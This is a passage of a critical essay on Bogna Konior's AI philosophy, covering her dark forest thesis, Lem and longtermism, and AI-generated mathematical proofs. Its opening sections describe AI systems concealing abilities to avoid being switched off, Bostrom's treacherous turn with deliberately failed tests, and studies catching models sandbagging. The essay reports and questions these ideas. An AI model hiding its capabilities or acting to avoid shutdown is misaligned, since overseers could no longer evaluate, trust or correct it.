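One objection is that the idea of machines hiding is anthropomorphic, because evolution gave animals fear and cunning, and a computer need not have either. When the interviewer from The Philosophical Salon raised this, Konior replied that nobody knows which traits are exclusively human, and that people had once wrongly thought emotion was. Liu's aliens copy human culture but remain alien. Anthropomorphism, she suggested, "might be a communication interface rather than an ontological assertion". On this view, people can deal with a machine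 as if it were a person without claiming that it is one.

Her reply defends a way of talking about machines, but the prediction that they would hide needs more support, because a machine will hide only if something in its workings leads it to. A better defence doesn't assume that machines have human traits. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running, so a machine that plans ahead has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it feels nothing. This argument is common in Western writing on AI risk. It applies to machines that pursue goals over time, and much less to a program that answers one question and stops.

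Konior's idea also seems impossible to refute. If a superintelligence had emerged and said nothing, the world might look as it does now. She accepts this, and told Cecchetto that she loves the idea because it creates "an essentially non-passable test". He compared it to a witch trial, in which the accused could do nothing to prove her innocence. Konior granted that the idea might increase paranoia, but said that encountering silence can also be humbling. She offers that humility as an answer to Silicon Valley's dream of a superintelligence that will either punish humanity or bring utopia.

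Humility is a sensible response to not knowing, but the silence is not evidence that a hidden superintelligence exists. A world without one would be equally silent, so the silence shouldn't change anyone's estimate. A hidden machine would also be detectable in principle. Dam assumes that anything able to act can be detected because it takes up space and gives off heat. A computer program can be detected too, because it runs on chips that somebody owns and uses electricity that somebody pays for.

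Frisch and colleagues note that researchers have found AI models deceiving people in tests, including by appearing less capable than they are. This does not prove Konior's thesis, because the researchers caught these models, while the machine she imagines would escape notice. Maggiori also leaves open whether AI lies because it learned to from human behaviour or because it is truly intelligent. Konior does not need such findings, since she is describing what a truly intelligent machine would do and could say the same if every current model were honest.

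Western writers had imagined AI hiding its abilities before Konior did. She says that thought experiments about AI have rarely featured a computer that appears unintelligent for its own purposes, but Bostrom described one in *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he called the "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is too strong for them to stop. He added that it might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming its makers. Gauntlett, in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*, summarises Konior's argument in almost the same way, saying that an intelligent AI would conceal any plan that might lead people to shut it down, and that people would find out too late.

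Konior could answer that her claim is broader than Bostrom's. His machine hides because its goals conflict with those of its makers, and it plans to stop hiding one day. Hers might hide even if its goals were good, since frightened people could switch off a friendly machine too, and it might never reveal itself. If she is right, good values alone would not make a machine open with people it had reason to fear. But a machine that really shared human values would presumably care about honesty, so Konior would need to explain why fear would usually outweigh it.

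Liu's aliens are an awkward case for Konior's definition of intelligence, because their science is far ahead of humanity's even though they cannot hide their thoughts. Lying gives the humans in the trilogy a military advantage, but it does not make them the more intelligent species. Some creatures, such as stick insects, also hide very well with little intelligence. A safer claim is that an intelligent machine could hide, and would if it had a good enough reason.

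### How Chinese is the dark forest?

Konior opens her chapter with three quotations. The first is a maxim she attributes to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s: "Hide your strength and bide your time". It fits an argument about concealed ability better than one about silence, because China under Deng kept a modest profile while greatly expanding its trade and contact with other countries. The second quotation is from Liu. The third is from the Canadian novelist Peter Watts, who treats inventing new ways to confuse observers as a mark of intelligence, so Konior's epigraphs include a Western source for the idea.

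She told Cecchetto that audiences in China were "very receptive" when she presented the theory, and that they recognised their own experience in her account of intelligence, which includes not always speaking one's mind. This is her impression of people who chose to attend her talks. It suggests that her account describes something familiar about human life, but not that Chinese people expect machines to behave the same way.

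Not all Chinese readers admire the trilogy either. According to *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (2023), critics in Chinese public debates have drawn attention to its social Darwinist and totalitarian tendencies. They reject the political outlook they see in a universe where the strong survive by destroying the weak.

Much of the reasoning has Western precedents. Liu drew on game theory, and Ou compares the result to Hobbes's state of nature and to the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" that the American strategist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), humanity is like an infant whose crying in the woods draws wolves. Konior points out that Liu's trilogy does not discuss the internet. Frisch and colleagues note that the writer Yancey Strickler applied the dark forest idea to online life in 2019. Konior extended it to machine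 intelligence.

Konior does not claim that the theory is purely Chinese. According to The Philosophical Salon, she reads it in the afterword to her book as an inheritance from the Cold War, with its espionage and secrecy. The United States and Poland share that history with China. *In Darkness and Secrecy* (Konior, 2026) also discusses a Polish model of concealment, Adam Mickiewicz's poem *Konrad Wallenrod* (1828), whose hero rises to lead the Teutonic Order, his people's enemy, and ruins it through deliberate incompetence. Konior also describes "Ketman", which means conforming outwardly while dissenting inwardly. The Polish poet Czesław Miłosz took the term from a French account of Persian Islam and applied it to intellectuals under Stalinism.

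Konior told Cecchetto that she avoided centring the book on her Eastern European background because she did not want readers to dismiss its thesis as "culturally relativistic". She is right that where people learn an idea does not settle whether it is true. People who have lived under surveillance may be quicker to see why a clever agent would keep quiet, but the reasons would be the same anywhere. The more widely these reasons apply, the weaker the dark forest theory is as evidence that people in China and the West think differently about machines.

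## Stanisław Lem and the Eastern European case against longtermism

Konior's other alternative to Western framings comes from Poland. She uses it to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for that view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Konior answers him with Stanisław Lem's 600-page *Summa Technologiae* (1964). Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, notes that the first English translation appeared nearly fifty years after the Polish original.

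Konior (2023) explains the choice of Poland in "The Gnostic Machine", an Oxford chapter also titled "Automatic Gnosis". She objects that writers often present non-Western views of AI as inherently more ethical or harmonious, then use them to correct the faults of Western technology. Nobody uses Poland this way, because people have argued for centuries about whether it belongs to the East or the West. She prefers to treat Lem as a theorist of technology rather than a source of foreign wisdom. She also writes that Lem set out to avoid an ethical perspective in *Summa*. By 2025 she was calling the book "a peculiar morality tale", a reading that better suits her answer to MacAskill, which has to address how to act.

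### A life among failed plans

Lem grew up in a Jewish family in Lviv, then in Poland. The Soviet occupation of 1939 disrupted his medical studies, and his family narrowly escaped the Nazis after the German invasion of 1941. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior connects his distrust of planned futures to this history and the decades of communist rule that followed. The Party liked his early socialist realist fiction, in which technology served social progress, but objected to *Solaris* (1961), in which scientists fail to understand an ocean that covers a planet. Paper was so scarce that writers saved what was left over from Party-commissioned articles on progress and morality.

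Lem found a scientific language for his doubts in cybernetics. Stalin's officials had condemned the field as bourgeois, but Lem could get books on it after Stalin died. He found that Norbert Wiener, like Darwin, did not see evolution as steady progress towards better forms.

Konior argues that people who live through upheaval may notice patterns in history sooner than others, and that these insights "pertain to all humans". This protects her from the charge of relativism, but living through upheaval can suggest an idea without showing that it is true. Others with the same history read it differently. The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who also lived through the Nazi occupation, titled his 1964 review of *Summa* "Information and Utopia", and Majewski, in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, likewise writes of Lem's "technological utopia". Poland has also seen deliberate political change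 succeed. The trade union Solidarity set out to change the political system in the 1980s, survived martial law, and in 1989 negotiated the elections that ended communist rule.

### The argument against MacAskill

Konior begins with Lem's claim that "there is no ahistorical morality". Lem thought people today somewhat resemble the Sumerians of 5,000 years ago, but that the morality of the Levalloisians, Stone Age toolmakers, would terrify us. MacAskill invites readers to look as far as 500 million years ahead, and Konior thinks whatever is alive then will probably not share today's moral commitments.

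Konior then argues that people do not control what their designs lead to. A civilisation contains what its members wanted, but also much that nobody intended. Her example is Max Weber's account of Protestant thrift, in which believers saved money to resist material indulgence and so helped to create consumer capitalism.

She concludes that "real futurism cannot preempt its own ethics". Forecasters who describe possible futures cannot settle in advance the standards for judging them. In her view, MacAskill treats future events and future ethics as knowable, and assumes that technological progress should by default make the world better.

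The Weber example is weaker than the point it illustrates. Konior attributes the thrift to "early Christians", but Weber was writing about Calvinists and other Protestants after the Reformation. The economist Davide Cantoni later compared 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found that the Protestant ones grew no faster. Refrigerators are a better example. Around 1930 chemists introduced CFCs as a coolant that would not poison people, but the gases damaged the ozone layer. Still, people can sometimes correct a result they failed to foresee. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering.

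Konior's description of MacAskill is also inaccurate. He does compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, but much of his book is about how technology could go wrong, for example through engineered pandemics or AI, and he doesn't assume that present values are right. Almost every past society accepted practices that now seem abhorrent, especially slavery, and he thinks ours is unlikely to be an exception.

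MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord also wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), about how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. They propose weighting an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, where the theories can be compared. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that animal suffering does not matter might still give up factory-farmed meat, because a 20 per cent chance of doing a serious wrong outweighs a small pleasure.

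MacAskill's greatest fear about values is "lock-in", in which one set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. His historical example is Chinese. Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for centuries, until the Qin dynasty enforced Legalism and the Han dynasty then made Confucianism the official doctrine, which it remained for most of the next two thousand years. Advanced AI could make such a victory permanent, since a program does not age and can copy itself exactly. MacAskill therefore wants to put off irreversible choices and keep many moral outlooks alive, so that later generations can correct this one's mistakes.

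Konior could reply that people can assign probabilities only to moral theories they have thought of, and that the morality of the distant future is unlikely to be among them. MacAskill also expects long reflection to improve people's values, whereas someone who took Lem's sentence literally would deny that values can improve. But Konior cannot take it quite literally herself, because she holds that humans are morally accountable for cruelty in a way that evolution is not, and she presents this as a truth about humans, not as a custom of the twenty-first century.

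### How far ahead anyone can see

The point about control is harder for longtermists to answer. Philosophers call the problem cluelessness, and Konior's bibliography includes none of the main papers on it. James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its unforeseen effects may be far larger than the foreseen ones.

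Hilary Greaves (2016) replied that effects of this kind are as likely to be good as bad, so people can ignore them when they choose. She was more troubled by cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this will help and that it will harm. Andreas Mogensen (2021) argued that anyone who cares about all future effects may then have no decisive reason to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children.

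Christian Tarsney (2023) asked how long the effect of a present action could last before other events cancelled it. As a simple illustration, if a reform has a 1 per cent chance of being undone each year, its effect lasts 100 years on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reform is much more durable, with only a one-in-a-million chance of being undone each year, the average rises to about 1,100 years. Roughly nine-tenths of that average comes from a possibility that is almost certainly false. Tarsney found that the case for longtermism can survive the problem of prediction, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

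Konior's argument therefore works best against plans to shape the culture or politics of the distant future, which later events can easily undo. It works less well against efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent. But a longtermist still has to believe that the lives that follow would be good on the whole, and Konior can ask whose standards decide that.

### Technologies that change who "we" are

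Konior still wants to think about the distant future, but she proposes a different way to sort the technologies that might lead there. She starts from Lem's passing remark that humans have not yet grown and that only their capacity for good and evil has. The Polish verb, Konior explains, suggests growing in stature or nobility. She infers that the technologies that help or harm people might not be the ones that ennoble them. Lem never returned to the idea, so the theory she builds on it is her own.

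Konior calls technologies functional if people use them to help or harm one another, as they do with medicines, weapons and power grids. An existential technology changes what humans are or what counts as knowledge. Her main example is language, which altered memory, thought and the sense of self. "Existential" here does not mean threatening extinction, as it usually does in discussions of AI risk. She counts cloning and making eggs and sperm from skin cells among the existential technologies that change bodies and identities. Others change how people come to know things.

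The distinction is useful because a list of benefits and harms would miss much of what language did, but it is less useful for making choices. Konior says that people may recognise an existential technology only in retrospect, perhaps after millennia, and that one technology can belong to both classes. She sums up existential technologies as "high moral opacity, high existential payoff". If people cannot judge such a technology by present standards, it is unclear how anyone knows that the payoff is high, or that pursuing the technology is noble.

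The idea also poses a problem for her argument from moral change. Moral codes have changed partly because people die and their children think differently. A technology that altered what humans are might remove that cause, for instance by letting one generation of rulers live indefinitely or by handing government to a machine with fixed goals. MacAskill's lock-in would then be an existential technology in Konior's sense, and past moral change would be a poor guide to what came after it.

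### The gnostic machine

In two short passages of *Summa*, Lem imagines a "gnostic machine" that handles more variables than human science can and produces a theory, perhaps as a system of equations. He then asks whether humans could use the equations. Konior thinks such machines arguably exist already. Her main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

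AlphaFold fits only part of the description. How it reaches a prediction is obscure, but the prediction is a shape that a biologist can look at, use, and compare with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold gives no general theory of why proteins fold as they do. Konior adds in a note that whether it produces knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Under a strict definition, knowledge appears only when people interpret and test the results.

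The mathematics of 2026 is closer to what Lem described. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

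The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, explains how they confirmed it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. The independent checkers matter because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such software during 2026. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, which he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

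The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

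Lem worried that people would receive a theory they could do nothing with. With a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, mathematicians can rely on the result at once, because they understand what it says and have excellent reason to believe it. AlphaFold produces something easy to grasp without showing its reasoning. The Lean proof shows every step, but is too long for anyone to take in. Somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Not every AI proof comes in this form, either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof.

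The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, asks what follows if nobody understands a verified proof, but expects AI tools to become considerably better at explaining proofs. OpenAI took a similar view of its later results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describing them as "a form of raw research data" and saying it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Konior needs a kind of knowledge that stays beyond human comprehension. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) does suggest that AI reasons in its own way. It compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cited for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and found that the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones. But a proof can be unfamiliar and still intelligible,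 as Euclid's have been to new readers for over two thousand years.

Computer scientists face a more ordinary version of the problem. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers they do not understand on important open problems. For the 2027 meeting, it limits each author to five submissions and requires a video for every paper. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, an author must give the talk personally, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

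The committee is worried about authors who cannot answer questions, but other specialists may understand their papers perfectly well, so this is weak evidence of a gnostic machine. It better fits another of Lem's predictions, his fear that science would produce more information than anyone could bring together, and would split into isolated communities and stagnate. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the same concern about libraries of machine-checked mathematics that grow faster than people can read them. A community may then hold a proved result that none of its members has read, and the proposal leaves open in what sense the community knows that result.

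### Deciding without foresight

Konior's criticism of longtermism does not apply to most warnings about AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". That danger would threaten people alive today, as would the loss of control that scientists warned of in Shanghai in 2025. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI system killing everyone would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives, without counting future people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes through ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without relying on longtermism.

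Longtermism affects how much people should give up to reduce the risk from AI. Someone who counts trillions of possible descendants might accept a very long delay to AI for a tiny reduction in risk, while someone who counts only the living would also weigh the patients whom faster medical research could save. Konior's doubts are relevant to that choice, but not to whether a model now in training is safe to release, which developers can investigate by testing it.

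Her own advice is to "lean into our fatalism" and "keep stubbornly pushing toward alienation, artificiality, the unknown, and the inhuman". It is hard to see how a regulator or an engineer could act on this. If nobody can tell where technology leads, that is no more a reason to push forward than to hold back. The advice also leaves out whether a step can be reversed, which matters more when people can foresee less.

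Konior quotes a sterner passage from Lem in the same essay: "One cannot simultaneously make discoveries and avoid taking responsibility for their consequences." Lem adds that this responsibility falls on those who understand the consequences of a decision and have the power to make it. That requires some foresight, if only over a few years, and it gives people who build powerful machines a reason to find out what those machines will do. Lem also called it "mandatory" to use technology for shelter and security, as preparation for anything grander, and he wanted civilisation to manage the growth of knowledge "so it can steer its own path". On this point he is closer to MacAskill, who wants to keep options open, than to Konior's fatalism.

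On a gentler reading, Konior is recommending an attitude for thinkers, not a policy. In her exchange with Cecchetto, she said that philosophy is "not about fixing reality, but seeing it clearly", and that the limits of human control are no reason to give up on social and political change. A government could then accept her view of history and still regulate AI strictly. But longtermism is a theory about what people should do, so an attitude compatible with almost any decision cannot replace it.
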